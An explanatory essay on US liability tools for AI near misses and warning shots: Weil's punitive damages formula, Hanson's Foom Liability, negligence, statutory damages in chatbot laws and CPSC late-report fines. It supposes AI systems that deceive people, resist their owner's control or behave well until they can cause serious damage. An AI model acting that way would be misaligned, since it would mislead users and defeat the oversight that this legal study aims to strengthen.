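A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, takes nearly the opposite approach. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would impose strict liability only once a frontier model has killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or done $1 billion of property damage. A large developer could pay for disasters near these thresholds, so the threat of liability should influence its behavior. For disasters it cannot pay for, the bill has the weakness Weil is trying to fix. The bill also leaves near misses and warning shots to existing law.

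### How precautions affect the award

Weil does not want every AI injury to carry a share of the catastrophic risk. In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive award:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> ÷ C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> ÷ E<sub>A</sub>).

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, which is $2 billion in the drug trial. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's harm and C<sub>T</sub> is the total expected harm that courts can compensate, so the first fraction is her share of the ordinary damages.

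The second fraction depends on whether the same precautions reduce both risks. E<sub>P</sub> is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to her injury. It is 1 if precautions that halve her expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 per cent. E<sub>A</sub> is the average elasticity for all the injuries.

Suppose 50 of the 100 participants were hurt because the system deceived them, with an elasticity of 1, and the other 50 because it made an arithmetical slip in their doses, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average is 0.6. Each deceived participant receives

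$20 million × (1 ÷ 0.6) = $33.3 million,

and each of the others receives $6.7 million. Together they still receive $2 billion. The developer saves more by preventing deception than by checking its arithmetic, which is sensible if a deceptive system is the kind that could cause a catastrophe.

The main difficulty is estimating N. Weil suggests testing whether a model could cause particular disasters and how likely it would be to do so. A jury would hear experts on both sides and use the risk that a reasonable developer should have seen when it trained or deployed the system. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.002 per cent instead of 0.2, the $2 billion would become $20 million, and experts on AI risk disagree by at least that factor of 100. Weil replies that regulators also need some estimate of the risk, and that juries can be inaccurate as long as they do not consistently err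 in one direction. He also thinks a jury is better placed than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed, but this advantage is limited because he does not want the jury to raise its estimate merely because something went wrong.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had earlier proposed a more mechanical rule in a blog post, *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so fast that people lose control of it. Hanson would also make developers strictly liable, with damages of

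(M + H) × F<sup>N</sup>,

where H is the harm to the victims, M and F are numbers fixed in advance, and N here counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, intentional deception and resisting the owner's control. With F set at 3, a failure with four signs costs 81 times as much as one with none.

Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil told AXRP that the formula seemed fairly arbitrary to him, that it gives every sign the same weight, and that many signs are matters of degree. A jury would still have to decide whether a system was "sorta kinda self-improving", and with F at 3 that decision would triple the award. One advantage of Hanson's rule is that M, a fixed sum, could make a frightening incident expensive even if it did only $10 of harm. Weil would accept a mechanical formula if one tracked the risk well,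 and thinks a legislature could write it into a statute.

### Why near misses still escape

People were hurt in the drug trial that Weil calls a "near miss", so it is a warning shot. Suppose instead that the system deceives the same 100 people but the drug turns out to be harmless. The risk of catastrophe was the same, but C<sub>P</sub> is zero for everyone, so the developer pays nothing instead of the $2 billion it would owe if the drug were harmful. Hanson's rule has the same gap in practice, since it also needs a victim to bring the case.

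American tort law occasionally punishes a wrong that did no damage. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997), a company dragged a mobile home across a couple's field after they refused permission. Wisconsin's highest court upheld $100,000 in punitive damages on top of $1 for the trespass. But the company trespassed deliberately, whereas a developer whose system fails has usually been careless at worst, and a negligence claim requires actual damage.

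Compulsory insurance is the part of Weil's scheme most likely to make a developer pay for a near miss. An insurer that learned of the deception could raise the developer's premium even though the drug had hurt nobody. But a developer has little reason to tell the insurer unless the policy requires it.

The scheme also needs enough warning shots. A 0.2 per cent risk means one catastrophe for every 500 such deployments. If all 500 led to lawsuits, awards of $2 billion each would add up to the $1 trillion. If only ten did, each award would have to be $100 billion, well beyond what insurers cover. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that with 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum, but with only ten they are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he accepts that his mechanism would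 not work for a risk that gives no warning.

### Limits on punitive awards

Under existing law, the participants would probably get no punitive damages, because those require malice or recklessness by the defendant. Weil thinks state courts have the power to drop this requirement, but he told AXRP not to expect them to. His reason for dropping it is that ordinary damages can be too low to deter a company whether or not it was reckless. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar argument decades earlier, and courts did not adopt it. Many judges and scholars see punitive damages as a way to condemn outrageous behaviour, and are uneasy about punishing someone who was merely careless.

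The Constitution also limits the amount. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a Utah couple had won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages from an insurer that refused to settle a claim over a car crash. The Supreme Court found the punitive award excessive. It set no fixed ceiling but said few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. The $2 billion drug trial award is 200 times the compensation. At nine times, the participants would share $90 million, less than a twentieth as much.

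The Court allowed for higher ratios where an especially bad act causes little financial loss or an injury is hard to detect. Ten years earlier, in *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.*, it had upheld a $10 million punitive award on $19,000 of actual damage, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victims millions. The main opinion borrowed the example of a man who fires into a crowd and by luck breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could reasonably award thousands of dollars in punitive damages to teach him a lesson. This reasoning is close to Weil's.

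*Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) is a greater obstacle. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer urged the jury to think of all the other smokers in Oregon. The Supreme Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not in the case, though it may consider harm to them when deciding how reprehensible the conduct was. The Court added that the potential harm it had counted in earlier cases was potential harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all of the $1 trillion in Weil's example would fall on people who had nothing to do with the drug trial.

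Weil's proposal has its best chance if a legislature enacts it. He argues that a statute would give companies fair warning, which is one requirement of due process. That helps with the surprise of a huge award, but it may not satisfy *Williams*, because the jury would still be making the company pay for danger to strangers. A legislature could avoid this problem by having the company pay a civil penalty to the state, but that would be a fine, which the state could impose without waiting for an injured plaintiff.

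*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) also raises the due process problem, and argues that punitive damages would probably not give developers a clear enough signal about which risks to reduce. It proposes instead that the government insure the uninsurable risks and charge each developer according to how much risk it creates. This charge would not depend on an accident, but the government would still have to estimate the risk.

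### Removing the warning shots

A developer could also respond to Weil's scheme by preventing the small failures without reducing the large risk. It might train its system never to deceive trial participants but leave it no less likely to deceive people when the stakes are higher.

Weil shares this worry and designed the formula partly to prevent the problem. If better training reduced the number of injured participants from 100 to ten but left the risk of catastrophe unchanged, the developer would pay less compensation but still owe $2 billion in punitive damages, or $200 million to each of the ten. It could reduce the punitive damages only by reducing N.

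Weil concedes that the protection fails when the developer prevents every injury. Reducing the number of victims from ten to one saves the developer $900,000 in compensation, but preventing the last injury saves more than $2 billion. This rule would give developers an enormous incentive to eliminate the last visible injury by whatever means. Weil also replies that developers cannot be sure of preventing every visible injury, because systems vary in many ways and a slightly different one might fail in public. This is plausible for systems that blunder, but less so for a capable system that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage. Weil accepts that other policies may be necessary for such systems.

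### The case for negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, who co-wrote the earlier paper with van der Merwe, offers a qualified defence of ordinary negligence against Weil's strict liability. He argues that courts applying negligence law can question the decision to release a dangerous model. Courts have held drug companies negligent for selling a drug that was too harmful for anyone to take, and he found no AI developer that had defended itself by saying its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. To help plaintiffs who cannot see a developer's internal workings, he would let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to kill himself.

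He also worries that strict liability would suppress useful models. A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers, but it may help defenders more. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the attacks the model enables and gets no credit for those it prevents, while a court applying negligence can weigh both. Weil would rather subsidise the benefits directly and make developers pay for all the harm.

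In his argument about bankruptcy, Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion. He gives the cost and effect of three safety regimes. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his figures.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus developer's expected loss | Cost plus expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
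| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society. A strictly liable developer can never lose more than $5 billion, so it chooses the basic regime. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so if a jury would accept the advanced regime as reasonable, that regime would cost the developer only $50 million, compared with $60 million for the basic one.

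Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but on these figures the incentive is too weak. If a jury would accept nothing less than the comprehensive regime, the developer is still better off choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy, which costs it $60 million instead of $200 million. Weil's punitive damages could change this, because a developer that expected to pay for the full expected harm through warning-shot cases would choose the comprehensive regime. Ramakrishnan's argument is therefore stronger against strict liability alone than against Weil's whole scheme, provided that warning shots occur and courts allow the awards.

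He also objects that, under both kinds of liability, a developer that tests for dangers and records what it finds creates evidence for future plaintiffs, including evidence that it knew of the risk and should pay punitive damages. Weil's formula would make that evidence more valuable, because an internal memo putting the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent could be worth $2 billion to plaintiffs. Weil would also hold developers to what they should have known, but plaintiffs will find that much harder to prove without records.

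Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could allow extra damages when a developer failed to discover or disclose a harmful incident. Developers would still owe these damages only if someone was hurt and won a lawsuit. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation of AI might be premature and that tort law was the better tool. He now thinks that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging, and that government officials or independent experts need legal power to check, before anyone is harmed, how developers investigate their risks.

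## Statutory damages: credit reports, biometric data and companion chatbots

Statutory damages put a price on breaking a rule, so a plaintiff does not have to prove how much she lost. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that regulates companies that compile credit histories, is a typical example. A company that wilfully violates it owes each affected consumer either her actual damages or a sum between $100 and $1,000. The court may add punitive damages, and a winning plaintiff recovers her lawyer's fees.

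Without fixed statutory damages, few people would sue over a small or invisible wrong. If a shop prints too much of a customer's card number on a receipt and no thief sees it, she loses nothing. Even if she lost $50, recovering it would not pay for an hour of a lawyer's time. A fixed sum also makes it easier to bring a class action, in which one plaintiff represents everyone the company treated in the same way. According to JD Supra, plaintiffs argue that a judge can approve a class more easily when nobody has to measure each member's loss. At $1,000 each, 10,000 class members could claim $10 million.

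In theory, statutory damages suit AI near misses well, because a developer would owe the same sum whether or not the user was harmed. But American courts disagree about when unharmed people can collect them, and the companion chatbot laws of California, Oregon and Washington probably do not allow it.

### A false terrorist alert

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a Nissan Maxima in Dublin, California. The dealer ran a credit check, and a salesman told him that Nissan would not sell him the car because his name was on a "terrorist list". The report came from TransUnion, one of the three big American credit agencies. For an extra charge, TransUnion compared people's names with a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It checked only first and last names, not birth dates, so it flagged many law-abiding people who shared a name with someone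 on the list.

TransUnion had already lost a case about these alerts. The jury in that case awarded one woman $50,000 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages, and added a handwritten note urging the company to revamp its practices. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000. TransUnion then began to require an exact match and to label it a "potential match", but still did not compare birth dates.

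Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts in their files. The jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in all. An appeals court cut the punitive damages, reducing the total to about $40 million.

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of the class had no standing to sue in federal court. During the seven months at issue, TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 class members to outside businesses. Those people had standing because their injury resembled defamation. For the other 6,332, the alert had stayed in TransUnion's own files, which Justice Kavanaugh compared to writing a defamatory letter and leaving it in a desk drawer. At the reduced rate, the share of the award for those 6,332 people would have been about $31 million.

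The 6,332 also argued that TransUnion had exposed them to the risk of a false report. Kavanaugh answered with the example of a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. That would ordinarily be "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit", in the words of TransUnion's counsel. He added that many class members did not know about the alerts and would first learn of their "injury" when a cheque arrived.

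Most people in an AI near miss are like the woman in the car. If Congress promised $1,000 to anyone who received a dangerous answer from a voice assistant, Kristin Livdahl's family still could not claim it in federal court. The ruling does allow a person facing an imminent and substantial risk to ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the danger, but that would have been little use against a fault Amazon fixed within days. The Court did not decide whether distress at learning of a risk could count as harm, but a user who never noticed the danger cannot claim to have been distressed by it.

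Justice Thomas, dissenting, argued that for centuries a person could sue over a violation of her own legal rights without showing damage. In 1790, the first Congress let copyright holders collect fixed sums even if they could not show a financial loss. He also pointed out that TransUnion had sent out alerts on nearly a quarter of the class in only seven months, and asked what percentage would be enough if that risk was too small. *Standing and Privacy Harms*, a critique of the ruling, argues that the Court probably would not apply the same reasoning to copyright because of the effect on the media industry.

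The majority objected partly because it held that the executive branch, rather than private plaintiffs and their lawyers, decides whether to pursue a company that has broken the law without harming anyone. Congress could therefore still let a public agency collect the money, much as California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI developers.

### Fingerprints in Illinois

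State courts do not have to follow the federal rule on standing, even when they hear claims under federal statutes. Justice Thomas thought TransUnion's victory might prove "pyrrhic" because plaintiffs could bring the same class actions in state courts.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get consent before they collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data. A company owes $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual damages if they are higher. Any person "aggrieved" by a violation may sue.

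In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued an amusement park that had scanned her 14-year-old son's thumb for a season pass. She did not allege that anyone had misused the print. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a person is "aggrieved", and so can sue, when a company violates their rights under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, even if they show no further injury. The court stressed prevention because a stolen thumbprint, unlike a stolen bank card, cannot be replaced. The same argument applies to any danger whose harm compensation cannot undo.

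The Illinois Supreme Court has not let uninjured plaintiffs sue under every statute that sets fixed damages. In *Fausett v. Walgreen Co* (2025), a customer sued because Walgreens had printed ten of the 16 digits of her prepaid card on her receipts, when federal law allowed no more than five. She had put the receipt in a ziplock bag and filed it. Her class had at least 1,596,850 members, so the minimum award of $100 each would have come to about $160 million and the maximum to $1.6 billion. The court threw the case out. Because the federal statute does not specify who may sue, the court applied the ordinary rules of standing, which require a concrete injury, and it found a higher risk of identity theft too speculative. Eckler and Sack (2025) conclude in *Most consequential civil decision of 21st Century issued by Illinois Supreme Court* that such claims can no longer be brought in state or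 federal court in Illinois.

The two cases therefore differ largely because of the word "aggrieved". That difference may not last, because the court in *Fausett* expressly left open whether people suing under a statute like the biometric law must also show a concrete injury.

The Institute for Legal Reform (2022), an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, complains of a "barrage of no-injury class actions" in which everyone collects merely by proving a violation. Public Justice, a legal advocacy group, replies that without such suits a company that knowingly broke the law "sees no consequences". A rule that requires an injury treats the Walgreens and TransUnion cases alike, although they support opposite sides. The Walgreens case supports the Institute, because the six extra digits on the receipts identified only the bank, and even $100 a customer would have been far more than the expected harm.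 The TransUnion case supports Public Justice, because the alerts carried a high chance of harm and the company had ignored a jury's warning.

### From one scan to billions of dollars

When plaintiffs don't have to show harm, the cost to a company depends on how courts count violations. White Castle, a hamburger chain, had its staff scan their fingers to see their pay slips and use its computers. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 current and former employees. According to Password Protected's *Seventh Circuit Delivers Major Win for Businesses* (2026), the Illinois court acknowledged the concern and suggested that the legislature review it.

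The legislature amended the act in 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method now commits "a single violation", for which the person can recover at most once. For collecting prints from 9,500 people, the most a company could owe in statutory damages is

9,500 × $5,000 = $47.5 million,

which is less than a three-hundredth of White Castle's estimate.

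The amendment did not mention pending cases, but in *Clay v. Union Pacific* (April 2026) a federal appeals court applied it to them. Reginald Clay alleged that the railway had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* puts his potential damages at $7.5 million under the old method and at most $5,000 under the new one, which allows a single recovery. Hutchinson's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* notes that the federal court was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule, so the state court could still disagree.

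For fingerprints, awarding damages per person makes more economic sense than awarding them per scan. The danger is that somebody steals or misuses the print, and a company that already holds a worker's print adds little to that danger by scanning the finger again.

### California's companion chatbot law

California's courts are generally more open to claims by unharmed plaintiffs than Illinois's. In *Askins v. CRST Expedited, Inc* (2026), a trucking company had given a job applicant confusing paperwork about a background check. A state appeals court held that he could seek the $100 to $1,000 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act without showing that the paperwork had harmed him. Congress had offered "actual damages" or a fixed sum, and the second option would be pointless if it required the same proof as the first. Another California appeals court had reached the opposite result in 2022, so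 the question remains unsettled for that statute. Duane Morris' *No Actual Harm Required* (2026) reports a ruling that lets people claim $10,000 each under a state law on background checks with no actual harm.

These rulings depend on the wording of each statute, and California's chatbot law is worded less generously to plaintiffs. *California SB 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if users might otherwise mistake it for a person. They must also have a protocol for suicidal messages and warn that such chatbots may not suit some minors. The act lets a person sue if she "suffers injury in fact as a result of a violation of this chapter". She can obtain an injunction, her lawyer's fees, and the greater of her actual damages and $1,000 per violation.

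"Injury in fact" is the federal courts' term for the harm that standing requires. California voters put the phrase into the state's unfair competition law in 2004, and in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011) the California Supreme Court gave it its federal meaning. If courts read SB 243 the same way, a user will recover nothing for a harmless failure. The method that helped the job applicant in *Askins* would then defeat the user's claim, because in SB 243 the legislature did require an injury.

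If an operator never told a user that she was talking to software, she could reasonably argue that her ignorance was itself an injury, but the argument would probably fail. In its favor, the court in *Askins* described the missing disclosure as the very injury that the statute was meant to prevent. But if every violation were automatically an injury, the legislature would have had no reason to mention injury at all, and *TransUnion* rejected claims over missing information that had no adverse effects.

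Under SB 243, a plaintiff does not have to prove how large her injury was. Suppose a chatbot without a proper protocol encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts, and he is badly distressed for weeks but does not hurt himself. He may struggle to put a dollar figure on his distress, and tort courts often reject claims for distress alone, but under SB 243 he has a fair case for $1,000. If his mother had intercepted the message before he saw it, he would get nothing because he would not have been injured.

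The conduct must also breach one of the duties in the act itself. An answer that gives a lethal dosage but has no connection to self-harm would probably not breach any of them, even if the user took the medicine.

### Oregon and Washington

Oregon's SB 1546, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles the California law. Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* notes that it applies to anyone who "controls or makes available" a covered system in the state, so both the company that built a chatbot and a business that licenses it could owe damages. A user can sue for $1,000 per violation, or her actual damages if they are greater. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* reports that she must have suffered a loss of money or property "or other injury in fact". The word "other" suggests that the loss need not be financial, but a user who has suffered no harm would probably lose.

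Miller Nash adds that the act gives the state's attorney general no power to enforce it. If only injured users can sue, a near miss will probably cost an Oregon operator nothing under this act. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the act excludes stand-alone consumer devices that work as voice assistants, so it would not cover the penny challenge in any case.

Washington also passed a companion chatbot law in 2026, HB 2225, but it sets no fixed sum for damages. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* explains that injured users can recover their actual damages, which a court may increase up to threefold, subject to a $25,000 cap. A user with no actual damages would therefore recover nothing.

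| Statute | Fixed sum | Can an unharmed person collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | $100 to $1,000 | Not in federal court; state courts differ |
| Illinois biometric law | $1,000 or $5,000 | Yes, in state court |
| California background check law | $10,000 | Yes, according to recent appeals rulings |
| California SB 243 | $1,000 per violation | Probably not |
| Oregon SB 1546 | $1,000 per violation | Probably not |
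| Washington HB 2225 | None | No |

California and Oregon could make their laws cover near misses by letting any user "aggrieved" by a violation sue, as Illinois does. But users would still have to discover the violation. A worker knows that her employer scans her finger every morning, while someone who reads a chatbot answer recommending a lethal dose may not realize that the answer is wrong. SB 243 requires operators to report to a state office on how they handle suicidal users, but bars them from including anything that identifies a user, so no one will learn from the reports that a chatbot put her in danger.

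### What $1,000 would buy

Suppose a legislature did order developers to pay $1,000 for every dangerous answer, whether or not it caused harm. The chatbot in the dosage example gives 2,000 lethal answers a year, each with an expected harm of $260, for a total of $520,000. If users claimed for all of them, the developer would pay $2 million, nearly four times the expected harm. If users claimed for only one in ten, it would pay $200,000, less than half the expected harm. The payments would equal the expected harm only if users claimed for 26 per cent of the answers.

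The sum fits other failures even worse. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each death is again valued at $13 million.

| Failure | Chance of a death | Expected harm | $1,000 compared with the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot omits a notice that it is software | 1 in 100 million | $0.13 | About 7,700 times too much |
| It presents a lethal dose as safe | 1 in 50,000 | $260 | Nearly 4 times too much |
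| It describes a suicide method to a suicidal user | 1 in 100 | $130,000 | 130 times too little |

Without any adjustment for detection, $1,000 equals the expected harm only for a failure that kills one time in 13,000. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe has an expected harm of $1 million, a thousand times the fixed sum. A single price for every failure would lead developers to work first on the most common one, which here is the missing notices.

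Legislatures can vary the sum, but existing statutes do not tie it to how dangerous the violation was. Illinois sets it five times as high for a reckless violation as for a careless one. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a jury could in principle use the range to award a sum near the top for a dangerous failure and near the bottom for a technical one. But the highest award is only ten times the lowest, while the expected harms in the table differ by a factor of a million.

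### When the total becomes unconstitutional

ViSalus, a marketing company, made 1,850,440 calls with recorded messages to people who had not given the kind of consent federal law required. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act sets damages of at least $500 per call, so the trial court ordered ViSalus to pay $925,220,000.

ViSalus argued unsuccessfully that most of those people had no standing. According to its own filing to the Supreme Court (ViSalus, 2023), the appeals court considered a single call close enough to a traditional invasion of privacy. A person can therefore sue in federal court over an unwanted recorded message, but probably not over an answer giving a lethal dosage that she recognised and ignored.

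The company had more success challenging the amount. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), the appeals court held that a total award can violate due process even if the sum per violation is lawful, though only "in certain extreme circumstances" (Congressional Research Service, 2022). It sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether $925 million was too much. Venable (2022) traces the test to *St. Louis, I.M. & S. Ry. Co. v. Williams* (1919), in which the Supreme Court considered whether a penalty was "severe and oppressive". The Court upheld that penalty of $75 against a railway that had overcharged a passenger 66 cents.

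Under *Wakefield*, a court may reduce a total award that is "gravely disproportionate" to the seriousness of the violation. JD Supra's *Ninth Circuit rules that excessive, aggregated awards of statutory damages* notes that the judges expected such challenges to succeed only rarely. The $2 million award in the dosage example would probably survive, since it is less than four times the expected harm and the violations could kill. An operator that omitted a required notice from ten million conversations would face $10 billion at $1,000 each, and would have a much better argument for a reduction.

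Nobody can predict how far a court would cut such an award. Klotz (2024) reports in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue* that a later ruling in the ViSalus case avoided the question. In *Montera*, a trial judge awarded $8.3 million where the plaintiffs wanted $91 million. Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Gives Plaintiffs Second Chance at $91 Million in Statutory Damages* (2024) reports that the appeals court told the judge to reconsider but gave no opinion on which figure was reasonable. When damages could vary elevenfold after years of litigation, a developer can learn little from them about how much to spend on safety.

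### One fault, millions of outputs

Under the telephone statute, each call clearly counts separately, but a chatbot law may not specify what counts as one violation. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns that Oregon's act does not define "violation", so plaintiffs may try to count every instance of non-compliance. If an operator has no protocol for suicidal messages, a court could find one violation in total, one for each user, or one for each conversation in which the protocol should have applied.

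How a court counts violations can matter more than the amount set for each one. Suppose one faulty version of the dosage chatbot gave all 2,000 lethal answers, and 500 people received four each. At $1,000 per violation, the developer would owe $1,000 if the court counted the fault as one violation, $500,000 if it counted users, or $2 million if it counted answers. Counting users comes close to the $520,000 of expected harm only because each user happened to receive four answers. If 2,000 users had received one answer each, counting users would also give $2 million.

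Statutory damages for lethal chatbot answers are best counted per answer, since each one gives someone another chance to take the wrong dose. Illinois's rule of one recovery per person works for fingerprints because repeated scans add little danger. If a legislature copied that rule into a chatbot law, a developer that had already paid a user for one lethal answer could give her the same answer every day without owing her more damages.

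## Fines for late reports: Pine-Sol and Horizon treadmills

Any company that sells consumer products in the United States must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal regulator, when it learns that one of its products may be dangerous. This duty comes from section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972. If the company doesn't report the danger, the CPSC can seek a fine of up to $17.15 million, even if the product has hurt nobody and no customer has noticed the danger or sued.

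### What section 15(b) requires

Under *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2064* of the U.S. Code, manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report a product when they have information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that it breaks a safety rule, creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, or contains a defect that could create a substantial product hazard. A substantial product hazard is a defect or breach of a safety rule that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. The number of defective products matters as well as the severity of the risk, so a small risk in millions of products can qualify.

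The statute requires the company to report "immediately", which CPSC takes to mean within 24 hours. A company that is unsure whether it must report may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. After that, CPSC presumes the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found. Suppose a kettle maker hears on a Monday that a handle has come off. If its engineers find that afternoon that other handles could come off and scald people, it must report by Tuesday afternoon. If they can't tell, they normally have about two weeks to find out.

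CPSC tells companies that "the law does not require injury or harm to have occurred" before they must report a defect, and its staff advise them, "when in doubt, report". Many reports lead to no recall because the staff conclude that the defect is not a substantial hazard. Unless the company agrees to publication, the Commission has to keep most reports confidential until it reaches a settlement, files a complaint or makes a public safety finding, so it can learn of a fault well before the public does.

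The fine is for failing to report a hazard on time. A company that reports on time avoids it however dangerous the product is, although the company may have to pay for a recall and can face separate penalties for selling goods that break a safety rule. A company that repairs the fault without reporting it can still owe the fine. If section 15(b) covered what a voice assistant says, which is doubtful, Amazon's quick repair of the penny answer would not have excused the company from reporting it.

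### Bacteria in Pine-Sol

Clorox makes the household cleaner Pine-Sol. According to CPSC's *Proposed Settlement Agreement, Stipulation, Order and Judgement, etc.; The Clorox Company* (2026), the company's microbiologists wrote a report in early 2019 about bacteria in storage tanks and finished cleaner. They described the bacteria as "possibly a Pseudomonad", one of a large group of bacteria that are mostly harmless to healthy people. One species, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, can cause serious infections in people with weak immune systems or external medical devices.

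Clorox later heard that some shops had cloudy bottles, and a distributor reported cloudy products in several locations. The company took steps against contamination but did not report to the Commission until September 2022, about three and a half years after the microbiologists' report. In October 2022 it recalled its scented Pine-Sol cleaners, including about 37 million bottles made since January 2021. In January 2026 it agreed to pay $14.15 million.

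CPSC's *Clorox Recalls Pine-Sol Scented Multi-Surface Cleaners* (2022) lists "None reported" under incidents and injuries, and the settlement describes a risk of infection without alleging that anyone was infected. The case therefore shows that a company can pay a large fine when there is no known victim. Infections from the cleaner may still have gone unnoticed, because the bacterium is common in soil and water and a hospital patient who caught it would have little reason to suspect the floor cleaner.

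Clorox admitted no violation and said it settled to avoid the cost and distraction of litigation. The Commission's staff thought that the 2019 report and the cloudy bottles should have prompted Clorox to notify the Commission. Clorox dated its duty from when it identified *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and said it gave notice promptly after that, and no court has decided which side was right.

In law, "knowingly" covers what a reasonable person would have known after taking due care, as well as what the company actually knew. This helps the Commission because a company cannot safely put off the test that would identify the species of bacteria in its product. The settlement requires Clorox to set triggers for species-specific testing, and to pass safety information to its compliance staff "whether or not an injury has been reported". A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from pleading ignorance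 after it saw a few lethal dosage answers in its logs and chose not to count the rest.

Fines for late reports would still leave companies some reason to avoid keeping records, a problem that Ramakrishnan worries about in tort law. The microbiologists' report is the earliest evidence against Clorox, and without it the Commission would have had to rely mainly on cloudy bottles.

In addition to the fine, Clorox settled a private lawsuit over bacteria in Pine-Sol for $5.65 million in 2024, according to Good Jobs First's *Violation Tracker Individual Record*. Clorox also offered buyers a full refund as part of the recall.

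### Horizon treadmills

Johnson Health Tech Trading, the American subsidiary of a Taiwanese company, sold the Horizon T101-05 treadmill. CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026) describes at least 874 reports between March 2018 and October 2022 of treadmills that unexpectedly sped up, stopped or changed speed. At least 71 of the reports involved an injury, and about 800 did not.

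A treadmill that speeds up by itself can throw its user off, so the reports of incidents without injury would probably have been enough on their own to trigger the duty to report. Johnson changed how it made the treadmills in February and September 2021 but reported nothing to the Commission. The incidents continued after both changes. The company and the Commission announced a recall in October 2022, two days after the Pine-Sol recall.

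Johnson is a weaker example of a charge without injury, because its customers were getting hurt throughout. They also knew what had hurt them and could sue, unlike a patient infected by a cleaning product. Under the shortfall formula, an extra charge was therefore more justified in the Pine-Sol case, even though it had no known victims.

Both companies must also change how they handle safety information, audit their compliance every year, and send the Commission annual reports for three years. Johnson must appoint a product safety professional to supervise its compliance and advise on when to report.

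### How the Commission sets the amount

*Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2069* of the U.S. Code lists the factors the Commission must consider:

- the nature of the defect;
- the severity of the risk of injury;
- the number of defective products distributed;
- whether anyone was injured;
- the size of the business, including how to avoid undue harm to small ones;
- the nature, circumstances, extent and gravity of the violation, and anything else appropriate.

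The severity of the risk and the number of products together roughly indicate the expected harm. But the fine also depends on whether anyone was injured, so luck can affect it. The statute does not assign weights to the factors, so nobody can calculate a fine from them in advance.

The statute does limit the total. CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) set the maximum at $120,000 for each violation and $17.15 million for any related series, for violations from January 2022. Each product counts as a separate violation, so 143 products are enough to reach the series cap:

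143 × $120,000 = $17.16 million.

A company that hid a fault in 143 bottles therefore faces the same maximum as one that hid it in 37 million.

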